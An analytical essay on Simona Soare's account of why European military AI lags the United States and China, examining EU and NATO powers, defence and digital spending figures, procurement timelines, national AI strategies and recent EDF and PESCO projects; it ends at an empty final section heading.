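# Simona Soare on why European military AI lags behind

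## The chapter, its author and its question

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, for anything from predicting when a vehicle will need repair to sorting intelligence, advising commanders and guiding weapons. In "European Military AI: Why Regional Approaches Are Lagging Behind", Simona Soare calls the United States and China the frontrunners in the race to adopt it and asks why Europe trails them. Regional approaches are the ones European states take together, chiefly through the European Union (EU) and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance that binds most of them to the United States and Canada. The term excludes what France or Germany does alone. Soare's question is mostly why cooperation through these two large institutions produces so little military AI, even though the countries involved are rich.

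Soare starts from the claim that AI and its "enablers" are driving a global revolution in military affairs. The enablers are computing power, data, networking infrastructure, innovative funding and skills. For example, a program that spots tanks in drone footage is of little use to an army that has not stored and labelled its footage, has no network to carry it, and has nobody who can tell when the program is wrong. Defence planners call building these enablers the digitalisation of defence, and much of Soare's other writing is about it.

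Soare argues that other writers often underestimate or neglect Europe's part in the race, or cast the continent as a "third way" beside the two leaders. She then says that Europe has to overcome its lag in AI investment and cope with the geopolitical consequences of depending on others. Only this opening of the chapter is free to read. Her openly available papers from 2020 to 2023 discuss many of the same topics, but a claim made in them may not appear in the chapter.

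*European Defence and AI* (2021), a short commentary, is the nearest of these in time and origin. Soare wrote it for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, the institution behind the book. She credits Europe with real progress on AI strategies since 2018, then explains why the strategies had changed so little. The EU's 27 members differ widely in technical capacity, and by her count only France had an AI strategy written specifically for defence. Each country runs its own projects, so the resulting systems may lack interoperability, the ability to exchange data and operate together. Governments also tend to use AI to improve existing equipment or plug gaps, and give less thought to new ways of fighting. Soare calls this approach incremental and says it is inconsistent with Europe's ambition to lead the world in emerging technologies. She saw little room to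 change course quickly, because the EU's 2020 review of its members' defence plans aimed at closer cooperation only by the middle of the decade.

The commentary's diagnosis is clear, but it measures Europe against Europe's own ambitions. Showing that Europe lags behind others also requires a comparison with them, and the commentary has no side-by-side account of what American or Chinese forces had in service. A reader could accept everything Soare writes there about divided, cautious European adoption and still wonder how far ahead those forces were, or whether they were also mostly adding AI to old equipment.

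### The author and the book

According to her EU Cyber Direct profile, Simona Soare worked as an analyst in a defence ministry and then, from 2015 to 2020, as senior security and defence adviser to the Vice-President of the European Parliament. She was also the Parliament's delegate in the negotiations over the European Defence Fund, one of the EU instruments whose results bear on her question. She then moved to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's foreign and security policy think tank, where she worked on transatlantic defence and EU-NATO relations. She later joined the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, where she was a research fellow when she spoke at the book's Geneva launch in June 2023.

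Soare now teaches strategy and technology at Lancaster University. Her page at the Royal United Services Institute in London also lists her as co-chair of two panels in NATO's Science and Technology Organisation, one on AI adoption and interoperability and the other on AI safety and assurance. She has spent most of her career in or near the EU and NATO, so she knows how they work and where they get stuck. That background may also have shaped her 2021 remedies, which rely on both institutions as potential "accelerators" of adoption. Someone who thought national programmes or private companies would be more effective would start with those instead.

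Five of her other works fill in the explanation:

- *Digital Divide?*, an EUISS brief of March 2020, is about the risk that American and European forces drift apart as the United States modernises faster.
- *European Defence and AI*, the RSIS commentary of March 2021, is about slow and fragmented adoption inside the EU.
- *Software-Defined Defence*, an IISS paper of February 2023, is about armed forces whose capability depends increasingly on software.
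- *Algorithmic Power?*, a chapter of May 2023, is about what AI can do for the EU's strategic autonomy, its aim of being able to decide and act on its own in defence when it needs to.
- *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU*, an IISS paper of August 2023, is about the digital groundwork that both organisations still lack.

The chapter appeared in Raska and Bitzinger (2023), *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, but its history goes back to 2021. The French defence ministry's library catalogue describes the book's texts as papers from a conference that RSIS held in March 2021 under the title "Building inclusive and trustworthy AI governance". Soare's commentary came out that same month. Routledge published the book in spring 2023, and RSIS lists it under 21 April.

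It is reasonable to read Soare's chapter as a description of Europe around 2021, unless a particular claim carries a later date. The works she cites in her opening date from 2018 to 2020. A draft of the book's Australian chapter, Devitt and Copeland (2022), *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, is dated 21 November 2021 and was on its way to peer review, under an earlier title for the book. This doesn't prove that Soare stopped collecting evidence in 2021, since her chapter may have changed a good deal before it went to press. But 2021 was before ChatGPT and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which changed European defence budgets and threat perceptions. Even if the chapter explains Europe's position in 2021 well, it may not describe the position in late 2026.

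In their introduction, the book's editors, Michael Raska and Richard Bitzinger, set contributors three broad questions: how modern armies fit AI into their modernisation plans, what strategic effect military AI has, and which variables influence its adoption. Soare's chapter mainly addresses the third. It follows three general chapters, on military uses of AI, technological governance and ethics, and is the first of the regional and country studies. In the studies that follow, Zoe Stanley-Lockman writes on the United States, Qi Haotian on China, Vadim Kozyulin and Samuel Bendett on Russia, Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi on Japan and South Korea, and Kate Devitt and Damian Copeland on Australia.

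Soare's chapter is about Europe, whereas each of the other studies covers either one state or two states taken separately, which makes the comparison awkward. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes how the US Department of Defense set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and later merged it into a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees AI strategy across the Pentagon. Europe has no office with that reach, because no European institution commands the armed forces or controls the money that such an office would oversee.

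### Who decides what in European defence

National governments hold nearly all the power over European defence. They raise and command the armed forces, set defence budgets, choose what to buy, own the data their forces collect, and decide whether to deploy troops. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and decisions on common defence policy generally need every government's agreement. Onderco and Sinkkonen (2024), in *The EU and Military AI Governance*, describe the EU's powers in defence as highly limited. The EU can send missions abroad, but its members lend it the soldiers.

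The EU does have money for research and industry, and experience in getting countries to plan together. Three of its instruments come up often in discussions of military AI.

The European Defence Agency (EDA) helps member states plan and develop military capabilities together. It has no forces and buys weapons for members only when they ask. In her RSIS commentary, Soare credits the EDA with a common AI taxonomy and glossary, and an action plan meant to produce more joint projects. A shared glossary helps when two ministries are writing one specification but mean different things by "autonomous".

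Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a framework in which groups of member states commit to joint defence projects. It has no fund of its own, so the participating countries pay, sometimes with help from the EU budget.

That help comes from the European Defence Fund (EDF), which pays for joint defence research and development by companies and research institutes from several countries. The law firm CMS reports that the fund's 2024 round supported 62 projects involving more than 600 organisations from the EU and Norway, in fields including missile defence, drones, AI and quantum technology.

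Suppose four countries want software that combines the pictures from their different drones. EDA staff can help them agree on what it should do. The four governments can make it a PESCO project and promise to finish it. A group of their companies can apply to the EDF for money to build a prototype. Each defence ministry then decides whether to buy the result, how many copies, when, and with what changes to suit its own army. No EU body can make a ministry sign the contract, so the EU can do a good deal to support research but very little to get usable software to soldiers.

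NATO has different powers, but they have about the same limits. Its members have promised to defend one another. They plan for war together, keep a standing command structure, and agree on technical standards so that one country's radios and ammunition work with another's. This makes NATO the natural organisation to handle interoperability. But according to *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), it has neither the capacity nor the mandate to monitor whether its members adopt a technology or to enforce its own standards. The allies' defence ministers endorsed a NATO AI strategy in 2021, and the alliance has since added a certification for responsible users of AI. Whether a headquarters or a brigade puts any of this into practice depends on national authorities.

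Most EU countries belong to NATO, so the same ministries are represented in both organisations, often by the same few specialists. But GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* describes NATO as putting interoperability and operations first, and the EU as concentrating on technological sovereignty and the resilience of its industry. The paper warns of "unmanaged decoupling", in which each organisation builds data systems and test procedures that are sensible on their own but incompatible with the other's. In November 2019 the EUISS and the Finnish presidency of the EU Council held a conference on how the two organisations might cooperate on AI. But by Soare's count in her 2021 commentary, the EU and NATO had held only two exchanges about their AI strategies since 2018. She blames much of the difficulty on institutional over-compartmentalisation.

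This supports her argument that the structure of European defence is part of the explanation. It also suggests some caution about the word "regional" in her title. If the EU and NATO cannot order anyone to adopt anything, their slow progress may largely be the sum of their members' slow progress, and calling it a failure of regional approaches blames the wrong level. The commentary suggests Soare would reply that the national and regional levels are hard to separate, because governments that plan alone produce systems that do not work together, which leaves joint efforts with less to build on.

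### Three meanings of "lag"

People who say Europe is behind in military AI may mean that it spends less, that its forces get working systems later, or that it has less say over the rules. These often go together, but showing each one requires different evidence.

The spending lag is the one Soare names in the chapter's opening, and few people dispute it. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, told an AI summit in Brussels that the EU was "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. In the same speech he stressed that Europe was radically increasing defence investment. Spending is the easiest of the three lags to measure, although it is hard to say how much of a fighter aircraft's price counts as spending on AI.

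Most of Soare's 2021 commentary is about a different complaint, slower fielding. Fielding a system means giving it to units that train with it and can use it on operations. More money does not guarantee this. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* distinguishes "upstream" innovation, or inventing a thing, from "downstream" adoption, or getting armed forces to take it up, and success in one can leave the other unchanged. It also notes that in the 1980s European countries had procurement difficulties and delays with new technologies, including reconnaissance sensors and microchips for missile guidance. Some of Europe's trouble with AI may therefore come from older procurement problems, which an explanation based on the peculiarities of machine learning would miss. Fielding is also the hardest lag to measure from outside. Armed forces do not publish lists of the software they rely on, so researchers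 count strategies, projects and contracts and hope that these reflect what is in use.

The complaint that Europe lacks influence over the rules for military AI is the least settled. The EU's AI Act is one of the world's most ambitious laws on civilian AI, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that it explicitly excludes military AI because national security is the member states' responsibility. Finabel (2026), a think tank for cooperation between European armies, finds no binding legislation on the use of AI in conflict, in the EU or internationally. Europe can hardly be behind others on such legislation, but it may lack influence over what the law should contain, and Soare's commentary urges the EU to take a prominent part in that debate. It is unclear whether a power that fields little military AI can do much to shape the rules for it. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* raises the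 opposite concern, that the alliance may lose some strategic advantage and military effectiveness by being among the first to publish principles for military AI.

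## Defence budgets and the investment gap

Well before the chapter came out, Soare wrote in *Digital Divide?*, her March 2020 brief for the EUISS, that the EU attracted only 8% of the world's private equity investment in AI, despite being the world's second-largest economy. Private equity here means investment in companies not listed on a stock exchange, including start-ups. Most of the 8% went to the United Kingdom, which had just left the Union, and Soare suggested that the remaining members might attract about 4%, roughly as much as Israel. Her source was a December 2018 paper by the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries. The figures cover investment in AI companies of every kind, including those a defence ministry might buy from, but not spending by the ministries themselves.

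Defence research was also uneven. According to the brief, seven of 27 countries did 90% of European research and development (R&D) on defence AI, though Soare's notes give no source for the figure. She sees a split between AI haves and have-nots that could make it harder for their forces to work together. Some concentration is unavoidable because a few large countries account for most of Europe's defence spending. Concentration does little harm within a single country, where one ministry can share the results with all its forces, but a Portuguese brigade gets nothing from French research unless Portugal buys the product.

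The brief also cites an estimate that closing Europe's digital gap would cost $30–50 billion a year for a decade. This comes from a 2017 report by the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians and defence officials. Soare noted that this was more than the EU members' total yearly spending on defence R&D, and thought they would find such spending very difficult to sustain.

A year later, Soare wrote in her RSIS commentary that joint European funding for research and technology (R&T), the early work that precedes developing a specific product, was at its lowest on record in 2019, at about 31% of its 2007 level. Comparing with 2007 makes the fall look steeper, because that year came just before the financial crisis and years of defence cuts. But procurement was rising again by 2019, so austerity can't be the whole explanation. Soare concluded that Europeans were more willing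 to buy equipment off the shelf than to develop it together.

### Digital spending in Europe and the United States

None of these figures compares what European and American forces spend. Soare (2023) does so for six European countries in *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU*, but she covers digital capabilities in general. That category is much wider than AI and includes office IT, networks and cyber security, which provide much of the groundwork that AI needs.

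| | Defence budget ($bn) | Digital spending ($bn) | Digital share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 64.5 | 5.3 | 8.3% |
| Germany | 53.2 | 1.1–1.4 | 2.0–2.6% |
| France | 46.7 | 2.8–3.2 | 6.0–6.8% |
| Italy | 27.6 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.9–1.8% |
| Netherlands | 16.8 | 0.6–1.1 | 3.6–6.0% |
| Spain | 13.6 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| **All six** | 222.4 | 10.1–11.6 | 4.5–5.2% |
| **Five, without the UK** | 157.9 | 4.8–6.3 | 3.0–4.0% |
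| **United States** | 816.7 | 55.2 | 6.8% |

The rows for single countries are Soare's estimates for 2022–23, and the two combined European rows are sums of those estimates. By these estimates, the United States spent about five times as much on digital capabilities as the six countries together.

Soare stresses how small a percentage of their budgets Europeans spend this way. But digital spending is the total budget multiplied by the digital share, so it is possible to work out how much each contributes to the gap:

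American lead (4.8–5.5 times) = larger budget (3.7 times) × larger share (1.3–1.5 times)

The size of the budget matters a good deal more than the share spent on digital capabilities. If the six countries had together spent the American share, 6.8%, of their existing budgets on these capabilities, they would have spent about $15 billion. That is $3.5–5 billion more than they did, but still $40 billion less than the United States.

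As a share of defence budgets, the European shortfall is mostly in Germany, Italy and Spain, which together spent only $1.4–2.0 billion out of $94.4 billion. Britain's share was higher than America's, and France's may have equalled America's. If Germany, Italy and Spain had matched the American share, they would have spent another $4.4–5.0 billion, enough to bring the six as a group roughly up to the American level.

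Britain is in NATO but no longer in the EU, however, so there is good reason to leave it out when assessing the EU. The American budget was 5.2 times as large as that of the other five countries, and the share spent on digital was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large. Budget size is still the bigger factor, but priorities now matter a lot, because the five would have had to roughly double their digital spending to match the American share.

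Britain's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because a ministry can rank high on digital spending by having old computer systems that are expensive to run or replace. *Software-defined Defence* (Soare, Singh and Nouwens, 2023) gives the same £4.4 billion ($5.3 billion) for Britain's digital spending in 2021–22, and reports that 47% of it went on upgrading and replacing three core systems.

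Soare acknowledges that her estimates are rough. European governments do not report IT, software and digital services as separate budget lines, so she had to assemble the numbers from many official documents. It can also be unclear whether a budget includes maintenance. Soare says that maintaining digital systems costs about as much over time as buying them, so a figure that excludes maintenance could miss around half the total cost.

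Her German figure also leaves out the special €100 billion defence fund that Berlin announced after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Soare and colleagues put the fund's digital portion at €21 billion. If Germany spent that evenly over ten years, it would add €2.1 billion a year to core digital spending of €1.0–1.3 billion, and the German share would rise to more than 5%. The even spread is only an assumption, but Germany, one of the worst performers in the table, may already have been catching up.

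### Spending on AI itself

*Software-defined Defence* estimates how much R&D money governments pledged each year for defence AI and machine learning between 2018 and 2022. The estimates are $0.8–2.5 billion for the United States, $0.3–1.6 billion for China, $0.4–0.5 billion for Britain, $0.2 billion for Germany and $0.1 billion for France. The paper concludes that the three European countries invest only a fraction of what the United States and China do.

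For the United States this is probably right, though the estimates are uncertain. Together the three European countries pledged $0.7–0.8 billion, close to the bottom of the American range. But Soare and colleagues suspect that the official American figures are too low, and they cite two much higher estimates. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, counted about $3.9 billion a year for 2018–20. The data company Govini put American spending on AI and autonomy together as high as $50 billion. The estimates depend heavily on what one counts as AI.

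The evidence for a spending gap with China is weaker. The combined European pledges fall within the estimated range of Chinese spending, and that range is a guess because China publishes no budget line for defence AI. Its 2017 pledge to invest a trillion yuan (about $149 billion) by 2030 covers both civilian and military AI. Western assessments cited in the paper put Chinese defence spending on AI in the low billions, near the American level. If these assessments are correct, Europe was well behind.

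The size of the defence budget explains less when Europe is compared with China than when it is compared with the United States. By the paper's count, China's budget was $242.4 billion in 2022, not far above the $222.4 billion that Soare's six European countries had in her later table. Money goes further in China than exchange rates imply, so the real difference was probably larger. Still, these figures don't establish that Europe's big powers spent less on military AI than China did. If Europe trails China, part of the reason may be how each spends its budget.

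Pledges are also poor evidence of spending, as the paper acknowledges. Germany reportedly allocated €2 billion to defence AI for 2019–29, an average of €200 million a year, yet its funding for key emerging technologies fell from €40 million in 2021 to an expected €24.65 million in 2023. France planned to spend over €100 million a year on defence AI, but its research and technology budget for 2020 contained only €61 million of AI spending.

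In 2022 more than €100 million of French funding for innovation and emerging technologies went unused. Soare and colleagues think the ministry has limited capacity to absorb extra money quickly. Where that is the problem, a larger budget alone won't do much, at least at first.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

European defence budgets have risen sharply since Soare made these estimates. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) puts the 27 EU members' spending at €418 billion in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 after inflation, and projects €454 billion for 2026. The United States spent about €920 billion in 2025, or 2.2 times as much as the EU. If small budgets were the main cause of the digital gap, as the six-country calculation suggests, Europe now has a chance to narrow it.

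Some of the narrowing may not last. According to IISS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026), the American defence budget fell in 2025 but will probably pass $1 trillion in 2026. The same figures show slower growth, of 12.6%, for Europe as a whole. European governments are also making up for a long period of low spending. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cites a Commission estimate that defence would have received €1.1 trillion more if every EU member had spent 2% of its GDP on it between 2006 and 2020.

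Even so, EU defence spending rose by about €69 billion in 2025 alone, more than the $30–50 billion a year in Soare's 2020 brief. That cost looked close to unaffordable in 2020, but governments could now pay it if they made it a priority.

So far, EU members have spent far more on equipment than on research. In 2025 they spent €115 billion on equipment, about 28% of their defence spending, and €17 billion, or 4.0%, on research and development (R&D). Spending on research and technology (R&T) was €6.5 billion, or 1.6%, about €1.9 billion short of the 2% benchmark that defence ministers agreed in 2007. Several major spenders supplied no R&T data, so actual R&T spending is probably higher.

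European Defence Agency figures show that R&D rose by 24% in 2025 and total defence spending by 20%, which lifted R&D's share from 3.9% to 4.0%. The agency nevertheless concludes that R&D has grown more slowly than defence spending overall. This conclusion is better supported over the longer run, since equipment spending has grown much faster than R&D since 2006.

The agency's data have no separate line for AI, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of this spending went to it. Some AI spending is certainly inside the equipment budget, as software in new vehicles and aircraft, but perhaps not much. In a review of American programmes, Soare and colleagues found that software made up only 1–2% of costs in major aircraft, ship and helicopter projects, compared with an average of about 21% across all the projects. A government that spends its new money on tanks and jets is therefore buying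 comparatively little software. AI spending has probably risen along with the rest of the defence budget, without becoming a much higher priority.

The same data don't show whether seven countries still do 90% of the research, the figure Soare gives. The agency says only that a small number of members still account for most R&D and R&T.

Private investors have moved faster than ministries. Bego (2026), in a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, cites an estimate that venture capital investment in AI with both civilian and military uses grew by about 80% in the EU between 2024 and 2025. Oxford Analytica counts more than 230 new European defence technology start-ups since 2022 and puts venture capital investment in the sector at $1.5 billion in 2025.

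Europe started from a low base, though. Bego reports that defence technology investment in the United States is still about three times that of the European NATO countries combined, and that European companies struggle to attract the large later-stage investments they need to grow. The investment ratio isn't comparable with the 8% in Soare's 2020 brief, which covered all AI worldwide, but Bego's findings suggest that the old weakness persists in a milder form.

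Venture capital is also only part of the private lead. Soare and colleagues estimate that Alphabet and Meta each invested $25–35 billion in AI R&D in 2021, while Europe's leading defence companies together spent about $21 billion on all R&D. Armed forces can adapt commercial AI, and by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had signed deals with the Pentagon. European ministries can buy from such companies too, but then they depend on foreign suppliers, which is one of the consequences Soare worries about.

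### Whether Europeans spend the money together

The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint R&D, is small compared with national spending. It has €7.3 billion for 2021–27, of which €1.07 billion went to 57 projects in the 2025 round, according to the Brussels research centre CSDS (2026). The 2025 round equals about 6% of what EU members themselves spent on defence R&D that year.

The European Defence Fund has no guaranteed budget for AI. Funding for each technology is set in each year's programme, as Breton (2021) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*. According to the European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026*, the Fund offers €70 million for digital transformation, which covers swarms of small robots and drones as well as military cloud services, and €16 million for AI that supports military decisions and training.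 Together these are less than 9% of the year's €1 billion, compared with €168 million for air and missile defence and €150 million for ground combat. The 9% is only a rough guide to AI spending, since cloud services are not AI and other categories include autonomous systems, such as a €90 million call for semi-autonomous ships.

Companies would apparently take more joint funding if it were available. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Unsettling shifts in the European Defence Fund* reports that they submitted 297 proposals in the 2024 round, nearly five for every project that won support. Some of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak. But EU-level funding is short while French innovation money goes unspent, which suggests that Europe's investment problem is partly about which budgets hold the money.

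National governments hold nearly all of the money and still mostly buy alone. In the European Defence Agency's data for 2025, joint purchasing, including with partners outside the EU, made up 24% of equipment spending, and European joint purchasing made up only 11%. Not every member reports these figures, so the real levels may be higher. The agency still finds that separate national purchases are undermining economies of scale and interoperability. Spending extra money this way could worsen the problem Soare describes by giving each army newer systems that still cannot exchange data.

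Joint R&T spending has recovered from the low point she described in 2021. The agency reports continued growth, although the total remains below the members' target of spending 20% of their R&T money together, and only nine of them reported any figures. The total also includes research grants from the European Defence Fund, which did not exist in 2019, so part of the recovery is EU money and doesn't show that governments are more willing to pool their own.

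## How European forces develop and buy AI

European governments mostly buy AI separately, so each writes its own requirements. Suppose two neighbouring armies want software that predicts when their trucks will break down. One asks for hourly engine readings sent over its classified network, while the other wants weekly reports from its depots in a different format. Two companies build separate systems that satisfy their customers. But nobody can pool the records to train a better model, and neither army can use the other's software without rebuilding it. On a joint operation, their repair units can't see each other's forecasts.

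Soare documents most of these steps in her August 2023 paper for the IISS. European forces operate thousands of digital systems, which they have built over three decades as self-contained units with their own data. By default, they share data only with people who need to know it. Vehicles and aircraft in the same battle network often use different types of data. Sharing has improved between the same services of different countries, such as their navies, but a country's own army, navy and air force still exchange little data. Some of the fragmentation is therefore within countries, where the EU and NATO have little influence.

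AI tools are divided in the same way because they depend on the data. Soare's example is predictive maintenance, which many planners consider one of the easiest uses of AI. France has introduced it for its Rafale fighters, but such projects generally stay within one service and rarely spread nationally, let alone to other countries that operate the same equipment. *Smarter Spending Today, Safer Societies Tomorrow* (Shamiev and Verdi, 2025) describes a related obstacle: certification rules still prevent countries from using identical equipment across borders, which raises costs and delays delivery.

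European forces also lacked many of the basic digital systems that AI depends on. Cloud computing lets units draw on shared storage and processing power over a network, but in 2023 Soare found that only France, Germany, Britain and NATO were using it for defence. Many forces still recorded the readiness of personnel and equipment by hand. When the EU organised joint ammunition purchases to replace what its members had sent to Ukraine, governments struggled to report their stocks quickly.

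Some of this evidence is hard to check. Soare relies heavily on unnamed officials and industry representatives, and the EU Military Staff's 2018–2019 survey of digitalisation is classified. Officials told her privately that the results were "not convincing". A public audit of NATO's operational command for 2021 is firmer evidence. The auditors found obsolete IT and missing links between information systems, and judged that repeated delays in modernisation had created unacceptable operational risk.

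### France's attempt at a common platform

ARTEMIS.IA is France's main attempt to overcome the separation of data stores, at least within one country. It is a platform on which the armed forces can combine large amounts of data from many sources and run AI programs. According to C4ISRNET's *France approves final phase of Artemis big-data processing platform*, work began in 2017 and the armed forces ministry expected delivery in 2023. Direction générale de l'armement's *Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022) records that the first order of the final phase went to Athea, a joint venture of the French companies Thales and Atos.

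The platform is now in use. Thales' product page, *ARTEMIS.IA*, advertises more than 50 applications and over 100,000 users. The French defence ministry says its in-house generative AI service, GenIAl, is built partly on ARTEMIS.IA. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) also gives GenIAl more than 100,000 users, so the two counts may largely cover the same people. People use GenIAl to translate, summarise documents and do administrative work. This is large-scale adoption, but it is little evidence of whether a French brigade can fuse its sensor data in combat.

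France also still had data-sharing problems. In their chapter of *The Very Long Game* (2024), a collection of 25 country studies of defence AI, Kévin Martin and Lucie Liversain suggest that France may have so many AI projects because it lacks a central data-sharing policy. In 2025, the French Navy's magazine, *Cols bleus*, reported that the navy was still planning the data systems its ships would need, partly on the model of ARTEMIS.IA. One ministry with one budget had not finished the work after eight years, and building an equivalent platform for 27 countries would be much harder.

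### Adding AI to older programmes

In her 2021 RSIS commentary, Soare gives two examples of incremental AI adoption. SCORPION is a French programme for new army vehicles, and TEN is a German-Dutch project for reliable battlefield communications. Both include AI and could grow, but she describes them as upgraded versions of programmes that were already at least a decade old. She sees the same incremental approach in the EU's 2019 concept for digitalising defence.

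Soare thinks that focusing on improving existing equipment conflicts with Europe's ambition to lead, and warns that continuing to do so could undermine the EU's aims of strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty. Better radios and vehicles may be well worth having, but a force that only improves what it already owns leaves others to work out what AI makes newly possible, and then has to copy them or buy from them.

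There is still a good case for incremental improvement, because armies keep vehicles for decades, and improving a fleet that soldiers already know is cheaper and less risky than replacing it. The Americans were also taking an incremental approach. In her 2020 EUISS brief, Soare observed that the Pentagon had concentrated on low-risk uses such as logistics and predictive maintenance, and Lauren Kahn titled her chapter on the United States in *The Very Long Game* "Risky Incrementalism". So incrementalism doesn't explain why Europe trails the United States, though it may explain why Europe falls short of its own ambitions.

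### How long a project takes

In 2023 Soare estimated that a digital project in European defence takes at least a decade to plan and carry out. Developing the concept takes two to three years on average. Procurement "can double or triple" this phase, and delivery adds three to four years or more. It is unclear whether she means that procurement alone takes two or three times as long as the concept phase, or that the two phases together do.

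| Stage | Years, if procurement doubles or triples the running total | Years, if procurement alone takes two or three times as long as the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Procurement | 2–6 | 4–9 |
| Delivery | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| **Total** | 7–13 | 9–16 |

A decade is a reasonable estimate of the typical time in both columns, but the quickest projects would take less. The estimates come from interviews, mostly with industry representatives, who have an interest in blaming delays on their customers. Still, official plans are consistent with the estimates. Most of the projects in Germany's, Italy's and Spain's programmes ran to 2035, and Norway expected its own to last at least ten years.

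Soare also contrasts these timelines with those in industry, where she says digital transformation takes under two years on average. Her source is a newspaper article about small businesses, which are a poor comparison for a defence ministry with classified networks and weapons to maintain.

Project Maven used computer vision to analyse drone and other surveillance video for American counterterrorism operations in the Middle East. In her EUISS brief, Soare reported that it went from prototype through testing and first deployment to a first round of upgrades in under three years. By contrast, the few PESCO projects developing AI at the time had no delivery deadline, so they could run for years without officially being late.

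But Maven was unusually fast. Soare put the Pentagon's average at 7.5 years, against its goal of adopting software within three months to two years. That average isn't strictly comparable with her later European estimate, but it suggests that Europe is a few years slower, a much smaller gap than the one between Maven and a ten-year European programme.

Soare calls the short American timelines misleading. They usually cover a prototype and a limited deployment, often only with the unit that tested it. Wide use is harder to achieve because it requires funding procurement, connecting the software to older equipment and changing how units work. New AI tools are easier to add to an F-35 than to an F-16, which was not designed for a digital environment. Soare quotes a study's estimate that some AI investments would take 5 to 15 years to yield products.

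Soare's main example of American trouble was JEDI, a $10 billion programme to give the Pentagon a common cloud. The Pentagon also planned to use the cloud to host a shared library of data and AI models, but a long dispute over the contract delayed the library. This happened even though the United States had one defence ministry, a huge budget and the world's leading cloud companies. Kahn likewise finds American AI teams cut off from one another and from the data they need. National borders therefore can't be the whole reason for slow adoption, though they add a problem that the Pentagon does not have.

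In 2020 Soare also thought that Europe might catch up quickly, since it had less old software to replace and could build AI into equipment still under development. Her later evidence makes this less convincing. Britain alone was trying to integrate and replace more than 2,000 old systems and applications, and some European forces had gone ten years or more without security-critical updates. Europe may have less old software than the United States, but it still has enough to slow its adoption of AI.

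### National strategies since 2021

France was once the only EU country with a strategy for defence AI, but others now have their own. The Dutch defence ministry adopted one for data science and AI covering 2023–27, and Germany has had a detailed AI concept in force since April 2026. France published its first strategy in 2019, issued a new one in 2024 and created an agency, AMIAD, to develop AI and get it to the forces. The Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* puts AMIAD's staff at just over 100 in January 2025, with 300 planned for 2026.

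The German concept, BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), responds directly to the problem of separate requirements. In it, the defence ministry commits to basing its testing and risk management on common NATO and EU standards, and to adding national rules only where it considers them legally or politically unavoidable, so that developers can design systems to work together from the start. The ministry also wants to avoid closed proprietary software where possible. If other governments make and keep the same commitment, there will be fewer incompatible systems. But the concept is only months old, and ministries have often promised interoperability before.

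In June 2026 the French defence minister declared defence AI an essential security interest. According to the announcement, reproduced in AASSDN's *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), France must fully control and protect its military AI from design to deployment. This is understandable, but allies can't easily connect to a system that is entirely under another country's control. BISI's *Airbus's AI Contract with the French Military* warns that France's national approach may widen the gap with smaller countries and make joint operations harder.

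Counting strategies is also a poor way to measure adoption. Stenglin reported in *KI im Militär* that Germany had approved the purchase of loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving onto a target, while it still had no strategy for military AI. Denmark is one of the world's most digitised societies, yet *The Very Long Game* places it at an early stage of adoption because its forces have kept investing in hardware ahead of software.

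### Recent EDF and PESCO projects

The EU is now funding more ambitious AI that goes well beyond filling gaps in old equipment. In *Europe's AI defence revolution*, Desmarais lists several projects that the EU selected for the European Defence Fund in spring 2026. They include a large language model that member states could run privately, an AI-enabled artillery system and STRATUS, a cyber defence system for drone swarms. STRATUS has a Ukrainian subcontractor, so its developers can test it on the battlefield. The language model could give smaller countries a tool they could hardly afford to develop themselves.

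Soldiers will not use the results for some time. Funded work starts when grant agreements are signed, and the Commission began signing those for the Fund's 2024 round only in December 2025, according to CMS. Shamiev and Verdi interviewed 14 people from industry, government and research. Those from industry and the expert community said the Fund had helped companies cooperate across borders but was slow and heavy on paperwork in getting prototypes into service. An official interim evaluation reached similar conclusions. Lappas (2025), in *Adapting not emulating*, adds that projects lack assurance of longer-term funding and that the application process is especially burdensome for small firms, although the Commission has started to simplify it.

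PESCO's record is weaker. ICDS's *Europe's Tech Challenge* counts 83 projects launched between 2018 and 2025, of which eight were complete. Even without the 11 that began in 2025, only about one in nine had finished. The count covers every kind of military project, not just AI, and some were always going to take a long time. But it gives no sign that PESCO has become a quick way to get new technology to soldiers.

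The EU has also tried to link research to purchasing. Its European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) has €1.5 billion to expand production and encourage joint buying, among other things. The policymakers whom Shamiev and Verdi interviewed thought that EDIP gave the EU all the instruments it needed but too little money. They may be right about the instruments, but governments must still agree to buy the same thing.

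France, Germany and Spain were jointly developing a fighter jet, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), and Germany had hired Helsing, a Munich defence company founded around AI, to work on the jet's AI backbone. In 2021 Soare had named Europe's next-generation fighter as one of the weapons in which AI would play a key part. The partners abandoned FCAS in June 2026 after long disputes between France and Germany and between their lead companies, Dassault and Airbus. FCAS was neither an EU nor a NATO programme, and its collapse shows that smaller groups of governments can also fail to cooperate. Tying the AI work to one very large aircraft project also exposed it to disputes that had little to do with software.

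### New firms and lessons from Ukraine

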